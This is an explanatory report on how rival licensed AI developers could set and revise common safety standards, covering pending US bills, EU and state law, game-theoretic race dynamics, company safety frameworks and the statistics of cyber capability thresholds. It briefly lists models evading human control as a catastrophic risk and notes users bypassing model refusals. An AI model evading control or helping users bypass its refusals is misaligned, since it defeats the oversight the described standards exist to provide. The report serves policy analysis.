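# Setting and revising common safety standards among rival licensed AI developers

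## Licences, standards and who writes them now

A common safety standard for frontier AI is a set of technical requirements that binds every company licensed to build the most capable AI models, whatever country the company comes from. The idea comes from industries such as aviation and shipping, where competing firms from rival states follow shared technical rules. In AI it is still a proposal. No international body licenses AI developers, and no treaty sets technical safety requirements for their models. As of December 2026, there are company policies, a European statute with a code of practice attached, two American state laws and several bills before the US Congress. Under most of these, the developer writes a large part of the rules it must follow.

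In *Frontier AI Regulation*, Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) define frontier models as highly capable general models that could have capabilities dangerous enough to severely threaten public safety, for example by helping a non-expert make a biological weapon or by evading human control. They concede that this definition is too imprecise for regulators to use. Lawmakers therefore tend to use computing power as the measure. The *FRONTIER Act*, a July 2026 bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, including later fine-tuning. Developers count as "large" if they have taken in more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI over three years. For "very large" developers, the thresholds are $5 billion and $10 billion.

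Governments use computing power as a stand-in for danger. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) explains that they do so because people often learn what a model can do only after it has been trained, while a count of operations can trigger scrutiny before training starts. The measure is imperfect, since better data and algorithms can produce a leading model with less computation.

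A licence is a permission that a public authority grants on conditions and can refuse. Smith (2024), in *Licensing Frontier AI Development*, divides model development into three stages (assembling the hardware, training, deployment) and notes that each could need its own licence. In Smith's example, Microsoft would hold a licence for its data centre, and OpenAI would need one licence to train a model there and another before releasing it to customers. A government could also issue a single licence at the outset, with conditions on all later stages. Smith warns against regulating deployment alone, because a rival state could steal a model from a badly secured data centre before its release.

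A developer with such a permission is a licensee. Conditions that are the same for every licensee form a common standard, and they also form a floor if a licensee or a state may go beyond them. An authority could issue licences without a common standard by negotiating conditions company by company, and a legislature can impose one standard on firms that need no permission to operate.

### Results, procedures and safeguards

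Some requirements prescribe a result. For example, a regulator might require a developer to protect its model weights, the learned numbers that make up a model, well enough to stop a criminal syndicate. The research organisation RAND has defined five security levels roughly by the kind of attacker each should stop. When Belfield wrote in September 2024, no company met the third level, which is meant to stop criminal syndicates and disloyal insiders.

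Other requirements prescribe a procedure. Smith proposes that a licence depend on verified tests for harmful capabilities at regular intervals during training, before deployment, and continuously afterwards. A requirement can also specify a safeguard, such as monitoring what users type into a deployed model and what the model returns.

If a common standard requires a result, each rival developer can choose how to achieve it, which suits a technology that changes quickly. But somebody has to be able to measure the result, and Smith described the science of AI evaluation in early 2024 as "very much in its infancy". A required procedure is much easier to inspect, because the company either ran the tests or did not, but a company could run every test faithfully and still release a dangerous model. Anderljung and colleagues try to close that gap by having the assessed risk determine whether the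 developer may release the model freely, may release it with safeguards, or must withhold it. Named safeguards are the easiest to inspect but probably go out of date the fastest, since attackers look for ways round them.

### The life of a requirement

A technical requirement starts as a goal. Someone then has to draft the requirement, adopt it, test companies against it, rule on whether they comply, and revise it. The FRONTIER Act as introduced in July 2026 (its backers have since revised it) is a convenient example because its text assigns most of these jobs to named people. The protection of model weights is one such requirement.

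Congress sets the goal. The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model helping with a weapon, committing a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. Developers must reach "acceptable levels" of mitigation, which the bill defines as enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. This balancing test sets no fixed limit on risk, so a model with larger expected benefits could lawfully carry more of it.

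A new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, would have 180 days to issue minimum requirements for developers' safety frameworks, which are documented protocols for assessing and reducing catastrophic risk. The Under Secretary would follow the ordinary American procedure for regulations, publishing a proposal and taking public comments before settling the final text. The requirements must cover the security of unpublished weights, among other subjects.

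The Under Secretary then adopts the regulation, and each large developer writes and publishes its own framework describing how it will keep its weights safe. The developer also identifies the risk thresholds it will use to decide whether a model is dangerous.

An outside auditor checks every year whether the company has followed its own framework. For the very large developers, an "independent verification organization", a private body licensed by the government, also judges whether the framework and the protections behind it are good enough. The verifier proposes its own benchmarks and methods when it applies for its licence, and the Under Secretary approves or rejects them. If the verifier finds the protection of the weights deficient, it prescribes a correction and checks that the company has made it. The Under Secretary must revoke the verifier's licence if models it assessed turn out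 to lack acceptable mitigation, unless the verifier had identified the flaw and recommended an adequate fix that the developer failed to carry out.

At least once a year, the Under Secretary would review the framework requirements and each developer would review its own framework. A developer that materially changes its framework must publish a justification within 30 days. Verifiers lose their licences if new technology makes their methods obsolete, which gives them a reason to keep their tests current. The Under Secretary may raise the thresholds for computing power, revenue and spending that define a frontier developer, but the bill provides no power to lower them. If developers learn to build dangerous models with less computation, some of those models will fall below the thresholds, and only Congress could bring them under the rules.

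So four parties write this one requirement. Congress sets the goal, the Under Secretary lists the subjects, the developer sets the threshold, and the verifier sets the test. Two rival companies could both comply while using different thresholds and passing different tests. Under a common standard, some shared authority would have to set at least the threshold and the test for everyone.

### Who writes the rules today

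Nobody currently writes licences or standards at the international level. Belfield proposes an International AI Agency, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, that would develop safeguards and monitor whether states and companies follow them. National regulators would go from being notified of large training runs to approving them in advance, as they already do for rocket launches and some high-risk biological experiments. Under a system called jurisdictional certification, the agency would certify each state's regulation, and states without a certificate could not import advanced chips. Belfield expected this to take years or decades, and governments have built none of it so far.

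The rules with the longest record come from the developers. Since 2023 Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and others have published frontier safety frameworks, which each company writes and can revise itself. In a typical framework, the company names a capability threshold (such as the point at which a model could give a novice substantial help in making a biological weapon), describes how it will test for that ability, and lists the safeguards it will add once a model crosses the threshold.

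In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, sixteen companies, including the largest American developers and Zhipu AI of China, made a joint promise. Each undertook to publish a safety framework, to set thresholds beyond which a risk would be intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risk below them. The Seoul commitments were the nearest that rival developers had come to a shared rule, but each company chose its own thresholds, and nobody had the power to penalize a company for breaking its word.

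The European Union went further by putting a statute behind the practice. Its AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires providers of the most capable general models to evaluate them, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. A Code of Practice, drafted by independent experts and published by the European Commission in July 2025, sets out these broad duties in detail. Signing is voluntary, and Meta declined, but a company that does not sign must show by other means that it meets the Act. The Code's safety chapter fixes much of the procedure and the list of risks that every signatory must examine: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, loss of control, cyberattack, and harmful manipulation. Each signatory still defines its own acceptable levels of risk but must justify them to the Commission's AI Office. Under the Act's timetable, the Commission has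 been able to fine these providers since August 2026.

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers that have trained a model using more than 10^26 operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must write, publish and follow a frontier safety framework, and the state can seek up to $1 million for a violation. The law sets no common limit on how dangerous a model may be. A developer violates it by failing to publish a framework, making false statements, failing to report a serious incident, or breaking its own framework.

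Suppose one company promises never to release a model that can guide a novice through making a pathogen, while its rival promises only that senior managers will review such a model before release. If both build one, hold a review and release it, the first company has broken its framework and faces a penalty, while the second has kept its promise and faces no penalty on this point. A developer's lawyers therefore have some reason to prefer vague promises to strict ones. Publication encourages stricter promises, because customers, journalists and competitors can compare the documents, but the law does not require the company with the weaker framework to strengthen it. Each developer revises its own framework. The California Department of Technology may recommend new definitions of the companies and models that the law covers, and the legislature decides whether to adopt them.

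New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, and it takes effect in January 2027. As amended, the act closely follows California's approach, including letting developers write the thresholds, and it adds an oversight office within the state's Department of Financial Services. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a review by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, describes an emerging consensus among state and international rules that developers must adopt and publish safety frameworks. That consensus covers the kind of document a developer must produce, but not how safe a model has to be.

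### The bills before Congress

By the autumn of 2026 many American campaigners no longer wanted AI companies to write the safety standards. In September a coalition that included Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), Consumer Reports and Public Citizen asked the Senate to let the government set binding standards instead. The coalition argued that when openness is voluntary, companies decide how much to disclose. Smith had raised a practical difficulty two years earlier. Expertise in machine learning is mostly in industry and universities, so a government that writes the rules has to hire or borrow it. Anderljung and colleagues, who included staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, had already called self-regulation an important first step that was unlikely to be enough. They wanted many kinds of participants to help set the standards and revise them quickly.

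Three proposals to regulate frontier AI are now before Congress. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them as they stood on 4 December. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department to set up a system of evaluations, and would let the government block dangerous models. The bills differ on who decides what counts as safe.

The FRONTIER Act leaves most of the standard-setting to developers. The original bill was referred to the House Energy and Commerce Committee in July (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026). Representative Lori Trahan has since proposed a revised version, which Jay Obernolte, the Republican who introduced the original, has so far not formally supported. According to Hashim and colleagues, the revision contains no binding federal safety standards and relies on independent verifiers for testing.

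Hashim and colleagues describe only one of the three, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, as a full licensing regime. The Act dates from 3 December, according to a release carried by Targeted News Service. A developer would need approval before releasing an advanced model. Independent verifiers would again do the testing, within the system the Commerce regulator sets up.

Of the three bills, the SAFE AI Act gives the government the largest role in writing standards. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and government evaluators working inside the companies would test models before internal use or release. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, could also require developers to limit how fast their models' capabilities grow. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of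 Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) presents the plan as "a floor – not a ceiling", and the other two bills also leave stronger state laws in place. By contrast, a federal draft from earlier in the year, the Great American AI Act, would have suspended state laws on the development of AI models for three years, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

Accounts of the White House's own approach are hard to reconcile. Mills (2026), in *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026*, reports that an executive order of June 2026 created a voluntary framework for national security assessments and ruled out mandatory licensing before deployment. Hashim and colleagues, writing in December, say that the MONITOR Act's licensing would in effect formalize what the administration already does. They also report that a White House body called the SI Force has given frontier developers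 until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. Practice may have become stricter since June while the order stayed the same. If so, officials are deciding the terms of release case by case, with no published standard for developers to meet.

All three bills will lapse unless they pass before the present Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and their sponsors will almost certainly have to reintroduce them. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take effect only 18 months after enactment.

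## Why competing developers want common rules but disagree over them

AI developers write most of today's rules for themselves, and many of their employees want firmer ones. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asks the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI development. They wrote that each company and country is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. Two simple games from game theory explain that pressure and why companies that agree they need a common standard can still fail to agree on its contents.

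### Why neither developer acts alone

Suppose two developers must each decide whether to adopt a costly safeguard, such as two extra months of testing before release. The numbers below show how well each does overall, counting profit, market position and its share of the benefit from added safety. Developer 1's result comes first in each pair.

| | Developer 2 adopts | Developer 2 skips |
|---|---|---|
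| **Developer 1 adopts** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **Developer 1 skips** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If Developer 2 adopts the safeguard, Developer 1 gets 3 by adopting it too and 4 by skipping it. If Developer 2 skips it, Developer 1 gets 0 by adopting it and 1 by skipping it. Developer 1 gains a point by skipping either way, and Developer 2 faces the same choice. So both skip it and get 1 each, although each would get 3 if both adopted it. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Exchanging promises does not solve it, because each developer still gains a point by breaking its promise.

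An enforced rule solves this problem. If a regulator catches every company that skips the safeguard and imposes a penalty worth more than 1 point, adopting the safeguard becomes the better choice whatever the rival does. If the regulator catches only half of them, the penalty has to be worth more than 2 points. Each developer has reason to support such a rule, as long as it also binds its rival.

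Real developers face this choice again with every new model, so they might be able to police each other. Suppose both adopt the safeguard until one skips it, and neither adopts it again after that. The developer that skips it gains one point in that round and loses two in every later round. With these numbers, cooperation can last if each developer values the next round at least a third as much as the present one and can see what its rival did. Both conditions are doubtful in AI. Many safeguards operate inside the company, where rivals can't see them, and a developer that expects the first company to automate AI research to gain a permanent lead has little reason to care about later rounds.

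The game applies only to safeguards that one company pays for but that mostly benefit everyone else. Companies adopt other safeguards without any rule because customers ask for them or because an accident would be expensive.

### When the argument is over whose rule

Suppose that a regulator will enforce whatever rule two developers agree on. Standard A would give Developer 1 a result of 4 and Developer 2 a result of 2. Standard B would reverse those numbers. If the talks fail, each developer gets 1.

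Neither company gains from cheating any more, and both prefer either standard to failure. But Developer 1 wants A and Developer 2 wants B. Their combined benefit is 6 under either standard, so comparing totals will not settle the choice. They now disagree about whose methods become the standard, rather than about compliance. For example, A might be built around tests and security systems that Developer 1 already runs, so that Developer 1 complies on the first day while Developer 2 spends a year rebuilding.

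An outcome is on the Pareto frontier if nobody can do better without somebody else doing worse. In the game above, A and B are on the frontier and failed talks are not. In *Global Communications and National Power*, a 1991 article on how states governed radio, telephone and satellite communications, the political scientist Stephen Krasner argued that states had mostly been fighting over which point on the frontier to choose, and that their interests and relative power explained who won. States agreed on rules for sharing the radio spectrum, which no state could settle alone, and those rules changed as power shifted. They formed no regime for radio broadcasting or for observing the Earth by satellite, where power was lopsided and they disagreed on basic principles.

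If the same holds for AI, the strongest developers and their governments will get most of their methods into the common standard, and a developer with a very large lead may see no need for one. Moving first would also help. If Developer 1 persuades a large government to require A, Developer 2 has to choose between a payoff of 2 and a payoff of 1.

An AI safety standard needs much more enforcement than an agreement on radio frequencies. Each station has a selfish reason to keep to its own frequency, because two stations on the same one drown each other out, whereas a developer that ignores a safety rule mostly endangers other people. Until the companies choose a standard, they remain in the prisoner's dilemma with 1 point each. Developer 2 loses a point for every year that it refuses A, but if refusing wins it B, it gains two points a year for as long as the rule lasts. The longer a standard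 is likely to last, the more tempting it is to hold out. States bargain under similar pressures, as a later section discusses.

### One requirement, unequal costs

Rival developers run different businesses, so the same requirement can cost one of them very little and another its whole business model.

Some companies keep their model weights private and sell access through an API, which lets customers send requests to a model running on the company's computers. Others publish the weights for anyone to download. If a rule required developers to monitor users for signs of weapons work, an API company would need some additional staff and computing power to comply. A developer that publishes its weights could not comply, because it cannot see what people do with the model on their own machines.

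A rule that never mentions open weights can have a similar effect. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) proposes measuring misuse risk as expected harm, which is the number of attacks times the chance that each succeeds times the damage each success does. It multiplies the harm that AI adds by a number that depends on how the developer releases the model. Public API access counts as 1 and restricted access as less. Open weights can count as more than 1, because users can copy the model, retrain it and strip out its safety features. Suppose the multiplier for open weights were 2 and the standard capped expected harm at 100 units a year. An API company could sell access to a model rated at 100 before the multiplier, but an open-weights developer could release only a model rated at 50 or less. The extra danger may well justify the difference, but the open-weights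 developer would still have reason to oppose the rule.

Common rules also affect large and small developers differently. A safety evaluation that costs $20 million takes 1 per cent of a $2 billion development budget and 20 per cent of a $100 million one. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic asks whoever decides which developers must submit safety analyses to try to spare smaller ones unnecessary burdens. A limit on computing power, by contrast, would constrain the largest companies and barely affect small ones. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), Lifland, who works at the forecasting group AI Futures Project, favours capping the computing power that companies spend on AI research. Lifland was responding to *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), in which Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposes instead to block the training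 or deployment of models that reach certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security. Both want to slow frontier AI development, but their rules would restrict different companies.

A rule's effect on each developer also depends on whether it covers public release or internal use. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) requires safeguards on the use of a model with dangerous potential for misuse before external deployment, but not before internal use or further development. A common standard like this would mainly burden companies that sell their best models and would spare a company that kept its best model for its own research. Amodei's proposed "waiting period" would instead restrict internal use. For 60 to 90 days at first, a developer could not use a significantly more capable model to improve later ones. Companies that rely heavily on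 AI in their own research would lose the most.

These disputes can arise even when every developer argues in good faith, because each has spent years on safeguards that suit its own business and probably believes in them.

### Promises that depend on rivals

The leading developers describe the prisoner's dilemma in their own safety frameworks. Anthropic's first policy, in 2023, committed the company to pause development if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of danger, as GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts. Anthropic dropped that commitment in February 2026, citing "a collective action problem", in which total risk depends on what several developers do. Anthropic argues that if one careful company paused, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". The current version, from July 2026, separates what the company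 plans to do regardless of others from its recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following" unilaterally.

Google DeepMind similarly says in its April 2026 framework that its safeguards will reduce the risk to society effectively "only if all relevant organizations provide similar levels of protection".

Google DeepMind and OpenAI go further and let a rival's conduct affect how much protection they require of themselves. They do this on the basis of marginal risk, the danger that a release adds to what already exists. When Google DeepMind judges whether a model is safe enough to release, it considers what other public models can do and how well their developers protect them. It reasons that if similar models have few safeguards, "the marginal risk added by our external deployment is likely low". It may also judge its protection of model weights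 adequate if it matches what others apply to similar models.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has a similar clause, which lets OpenAI relax its own requirements if a rival releases a highly dangerous system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened, announce the change publicly, and judge that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also remain more protective than the rival. Fortune (2025) reported that before April 2025, OpenAI had said it would not release any model above "medium risk". OpenAI (2026) said in May that the framework remains the foundation of its approach.

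Anthropic's commitments to delay apply only in certain competitive situations. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match its most capable model, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong case that it has contained catastrophic risk. If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models have strong safety measures, it will delay until it matches those measures. These commitments don't cover a close race with at least one careless rival, which is the situation in the prisoner's dilemma. Anthropic writes that it would strongly consider pausing in other cases but does not promise to.

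One developer with weak safeguards could therefore loosen several companies' safety frameworks. Suppose a fourth developer releases a model that can guide a novice towards a biological weapon, with hardly any safeguards. Google DeepMind may conclude that releasing its own lightly protected model would add little risk, since anyone can already get this help. OpenAI may relax its requirements as long as its safeguards remain stronger than the fourth developer's. Anthropic's promise to match its competitors on safety would no longer apply, because one of them is careless, but it still plans to keep its existing protections against such weapons.

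A reasonable argument for these clauses is that if a dangerous ability is already free to download, restricting access to another copy may achieve little. But several small increases in risk can add up to a large one, and a would-be attacker who fails with one model can try the next. Safeguards could also stay loose after the reason for loosening them is gone. If the fourth developer withdrew its model, the others' lightly protected models would already be on the market, and Google DeepMind could cite OpenAI's model as a reason to leave its own unchanged.

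A common standard could prevent this by measuring risk from a fixed starting point. Anthropic already does something like this in one threshold, where it asks whether a well-resourced team could use a model to do weapons work that would otherwise require one of a few hundred world-leading specialists. Anthropic gives a world with only the best AI models of 2023 as an example of "otherwise". A rival's careless release in 2027 would not change that baseline. Developers would still have to agree on thresholds, which they currently word in ways that are hard to compare.

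### Anthropic's delay of November 2026

On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, though no rule required it to. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes his explanation that the company wanted a higher standard of security and alignment (making a model behave as people intend) than it then had. No incident had prompted the decision. Amodei called the delay "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Anthropic will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress by January, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). The company also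 moved more than 100 technical employees from teams that advance capabilities to alignment and related projects (Rojas, 2026, *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*).

Lifland reports that, in the AI Futures Project's modelling, the six-week delay to pretraining postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, though Lifland considers this a slight underestimate. The effect is probably small because Anthropic's research continues in the meantime, and pretraining can use the results when it starts. The group also estimates the effect of a 14-day wait before using new models for AI research, which Anthropic is adopting as an experiment. This would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks if it stayed in force throughout the period of rapid progress. A 60-to-90-day wait would delay it by about two months if it covered every model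 improvement from January 2027. These figures are medians of very wide ranges, so the comparison between measures is more reliable than any single figure.

The estimate measures only part of what Anthropic wanted from the delay. Better protection against theft would be worth having even if dangerous capabilities arrived on nearly the same date. But six weeks is a large sacrifice by the industry's standards, and the delay did very little to slow AI down.

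Investors did not visibly punish the company either. Its shares rose 15.9 per cent on the day of the announcement, less than two weeks after their stock market debut. One day's trading proves little, but the payoff of 0 for acting alone may be too low. Amodei has long argued that good practices spread through a "Race to the Top", because recruits and customers favour responsible companies and competitors then copy them. As some evidence for this, Constantin (2026), in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*, reports that Amodei committed Anthropic in September to giving outside evaluators employee-like access, and that OpenAI promised to match it. Admitting evaluators is a much smaller sacrifice than falling behind, though. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic's strategy also draws its rivals into a faster race towards superintelligence,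 and that even the best practices it sets are far from good enough.

Outsiders also cannot easily tell how much Anthropic gave up. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether the company had finished pretraining one set of models and would use the six weeks for later stages of training, as it might have done anyway. Mutual restraint is hard to sustain when a rival can reasonably ask whether a developer gave up anything.

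Amodei considers a full stop "both infeasible and undesirable" because he believes authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, the benefits are great and safe development is possible. Another commenter argued that stopping alone would be a mistake for Anthropic if things have an 80 per cent chance of going well with it in the race and only 60 per cent without it. This reasoning is sound if the numbers are right, but every developer that trusts itself more than its rivals can reason the same way. Lifland wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible and try hard to negotiate an international slowdown, resuming only if the talks failed and China seemed determined to race.

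## Writing thresholds that every developer can be tested against

A capability threshold can bind rival developers equally only if they all define it the same way and an outsider can check whether a model has crossed it. Most of today's thresholds meet neither condition. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed twelve company policies in December 2025. All twelve promised safeguards on released models, but only nine set capability thresholds. Nine gave conditions for halting a release, eight gave them for halting development, and seven promised to test for a model's full abilities. Without that last promise, a developer could run a weak test and report that a dangerous model was harmless.

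The policies also covered different dangers. Google DeepMind's covered weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, automated AI research and misalignment, while Meta's covered only cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons.

METR's count is a year old, and Anthropic has since rewritten its policy. The version METR counted listed cyberattack as a risk but left the threshold undecided. Anterola and colleagues note that Anthropic dropped the category in February 2026. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists no cyber threshold among the policy changes since the previous report. Anthropic also says it cannot yet specify in detail which evaluations it will use to determine whether a model has crossed a threshold. It asks instead for a strong argument for safety, and concedes that developers may have very different ideas of a good one.

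### Describing abilities or harms

OpenAI's cyber thresholds describe what a model can do. A model reaches the "High" level if it can automate whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or automate the discovery and exploitation of useful software flaws. Google DeepMind's threshold depends on the resulting harm, and a model reaches it when it gives enough help with major attacks to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale". Anterola and colleagues quote this wording from the September 2025 version of the company's framework, which was updated in April 2026.

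An evaluator can apply OpenAI's wording by testing the model. Applying Google DeepMind's wording also requires estimating who would use the model, how often, and how much damage would follow. The same model could therefore cross OpenAI's threshold but not Google DeepMind's.

The companies also measure a model's help against different baselines. For biological weapons, OpenAI's baseline is the tools available in 2021, and Google DeepMind's is a world without generative AI. Anthropic's baseline for novel weapons is the best AI models of 2023. The same model could add a great deal to what people could do in 2021 but much less to what they could do with a 2023 chatbot.

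Two releases in April 2026 show the practical effect. OpenAI classed GPT-5.5 as High for cyber risk, added safeguards and opened a programme for vetted users. Anthropic's Mythos Preview finished a simulated attack in six of ten attempts, while GPT-5.5 finished the same attack in two of ten. Anthropic's safety policy required no response because it had no cyber threshold, though the company chose to restrict access to the model.

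A threshold also needs a rule for doubtful cases. OpenAI treated GPT-5 as High for biological and chemical risk although it had no definitive evidence that the model had reached that level. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that, based on the company's own tests and experts' assessments, it could not rule out the next level, "Critical", for a coming model called Astra. Both choices were cautious, but a company in a greater hurry could decide from similar evidence that its model was below the threshold. A common standard would have to settle who bears the burden of proof as well as where the threshold is.

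### What formal risk standards would add

Other industries have written procedures for setting such thresholds. *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy et al., 2025) compares the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Meta with international risk-management standards, chiefly those of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). Under the ISO standards, an organisation decides how to measure the likelihood and severity of harm and how to determine the level of risk, then compares each risk with the criteria it has set. The AI companies mostly set a threshold for what a model can do without stating how it relates to likelihood and severity, and they seldom explain why they chose it. It is also unclear whether a company's top level for weapons represents the same amount of risk as its top level for AI research.

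In aviation, a failure that would prevent an aircraft from flying on and landing safely must happen less than once in a billion flight hours, which is about 114,000 years of continuous flying by one aircraft. A regulator can hold any manufacturer to that limit, whatever the aircraft's design.

AI developers could not simply adopt the ISO standards. ISO reviews its standards only every five years, and ISO 31000, its general risk management standard, names no particular tests. The companies' frameworks are better suited to AI in several ways. Microsoft and Anthropic use a quick early assessment to decide whether a model needs a thorough one, and Google DeepMind tests models together with the kind of software people are likely to build around them. Several companies also have outsiders test their models, which the formal standards rarely mention. Ziosi and colleagues want future standards to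 combine the two approaches, especially by translating test results into the likelihood and severity of real harm.

### Expected harm as a common unit

Anterola and colleagues attempt that translation for cyberattacks and biological weapons. For each kind of attack, they calculate the expected annual harm (attempts × chance of success × harm per success) with and without the AI model. They then multiply the difference by a factor for the release method, which is 1 for public API access.

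Here is an example with invented numbers, for one type of online fraud.

| | Attempts per year | Chance of success | Harm per success | Expected harm per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Without the model** | 10,000 | 10% | $20,000 | $20 million |
| **With the model** | 12,000 | 15% | $20,000 | $36 million |

The model adds $16 million of risk a year if the developer sells access to everyone. That figure becomes $32 million if the developer publishes the weights, assuming a multiplier of 2, and $0.8 million if it sells only to vetted customers, assuming a multiplier of 0.05. If the common standard allowed $4 million, the developer could sell to vetted customers but could not open the API to the public or publish the weights. Since $4 million is a quarter of $16 million, the regulator can also calculate that any other method of release would have to remove at least three quarters of the risk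 of public access.

This puts OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's thresholds on one scale. It also gives an auditor specific things to measure, such as how often impostors pass the identity checks and how often users bypass the model's refusals. The numbers are hard to find.

Anterola and colleagues ran the calculation for all cybercrime and a model as capable as Mythos Preview.

| How the developer releases the model | Added harm per year |
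|---|---|
| Open weights | $135.8 billion |
| Public API | $67.9 billion |
| API with safety filters | $39.3 billion |
| API for vetted customers | $0.32 billion |
| Internal use only | under $0.01 billion |

They compare these sums with the $1 billion figure in California's SB 53. The comparison is loose because the law's figure applies to a single incident and theirs is a yearly total made up mostly of small crimes.

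Few of the inputs are measurements. The calculation starts with an outside estimate that cybercrime costs about $500 billion a year, with a 90 per cent confidence interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. One important success rate comes from a cyber test. The authors acknowledge that they chose nearly everything else themselves: how the $500 billion divides among ten kinds of attack, how many extra attacks AI would cause, most of the success rates, and the release multipliers. Their one firm claim is that public access to such a model adds more than $1 billion a year to the cost of cybercrime, which holds even if that cost is now only $100 billion. The figure for vetted customers depends on multipliers for which they cite no source.

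The model also leaves out the benefits of AI to defenders. About 73 per cent of the $67.9 billion comes from phishing, email fraud and ordinary malware, where the authors believe defensive AI is most mature. If defences cancelled three quarters of that part, the total would fall to $30.7 billion, still far above $1 billion.

A bigger problem is that the result hardly depends on how good the model is at sophisticated attacks. The same calculation gives $49.9 billion for a model that never completes the simulated attack. That is about fifty times the reference figure, yet the model would not cross the cyber threshold that Anterola and colleagues propose. They say that their threshold does not depend on the dollar figures, so expected harm has not yet produced a usable threshold, even in the area with the best data.

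### A cyber floor that turns on one success

The proposed cyber floor uses a practice range, a simulated company network in which an attack takes 32 steps. The UK AI Security Institute has run successive models through it, and none released before 2026 had finished all 32 steps. Under the proposal, a developer must add safeguards once its model's rate of full completions is "distinguishable from zero". The test allows each attempt 100 million tokens (the chunks of text a model reads and writes) and fixes the number of attempts in advance. Anterola and colleagues also propose higher thresholds, for finding software flaws unaided and for breaking into well-defended systems.

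The rule treats a success rate as distinguishable from zero if its lower confidence bound is above zero. This bound is roughly the lowest true success rate that fits the results, and the Clopper–Pearson method calculates it exactly. If a model fails all ten attempts, the bound is zero. If it succeeds once in ten, the bound is about 0.25 per cent at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. One success puts the bound above zero however many attempts there are, so the statistical condition adds nothing and the rule only requires one success.

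One advantage of a one-success rule is that a model that cannot do the task at all will never trigger it. A threshold at zero is also easier to defend than one at 5 per cent, because nobody has to justify the choice of 5. But the rule misses many models that can do the task occasionally. A model that succeeds 5 per cent of the time has a 0.95 chance of failing any one attempt, so its chance of failing ten in a row is 0.95^10, or about 60 per cent.

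| Number of attempts | Chance of no success if the true rate is 5% | Chance of no success if the true rate is 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 77% | 95% |
| 10 | 60% | 90% |
| 20 | 36% | 82% |
| 60 | 5% | 55% |

Whoever chooses the number of attempts therefore decides how strict the rule is. If developers could choose, they would have a reason to run only five. Retests matter just as much. If a model has a 5 per cent success rate and its developer may run the ten-attempt test twice and submit the better result, that result will show no successes about 84 per cent of the time. A common standard has to fix the number of attempts and require developers to report every attempt.

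A model's failure on every attempt in a small test doesn't show that its success rate is low. Anterola and colleagues list Claude Opus 4.6, which failed all ten attempts, as having a success rate below 5 per cent, but ten failures are consistent with a true rate of up to about 31 per cent. A standard that put the burden of proof on the developer could require the upper confidence bound, rather than the observed rate, to stay below a limit. To show that a model succeeds less than 5 per cent of the time, a developer would then need 72 failures in a row. That would take 7.2 billion tokens of testing, which a large company could afford more easily than a small one.

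The standard also needs to set the computing budget for tests. Models got up to 59 per cent better at the range when testers raised the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens, with no sign of levelling off. A model that fails ten times at 100 million tokens might succeed at a billion. Without a set budget, a developer could pass by testing with few tokens, while a patient attacker used many more.

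The rest of the test set-up includes the software that connects the model to its tools, the instructions it receives and the choice of tasks. Differences in these can make scores hard to compare. On CyberGym, another cyber test, the best score on the full set of 1,507 tasks was about 20 per cent, while OpenAI reported 81.8 per cent for GPT-5.5 on a subset, using its own software. Nobody can tell from those two scores how much of the gap comes from the model.

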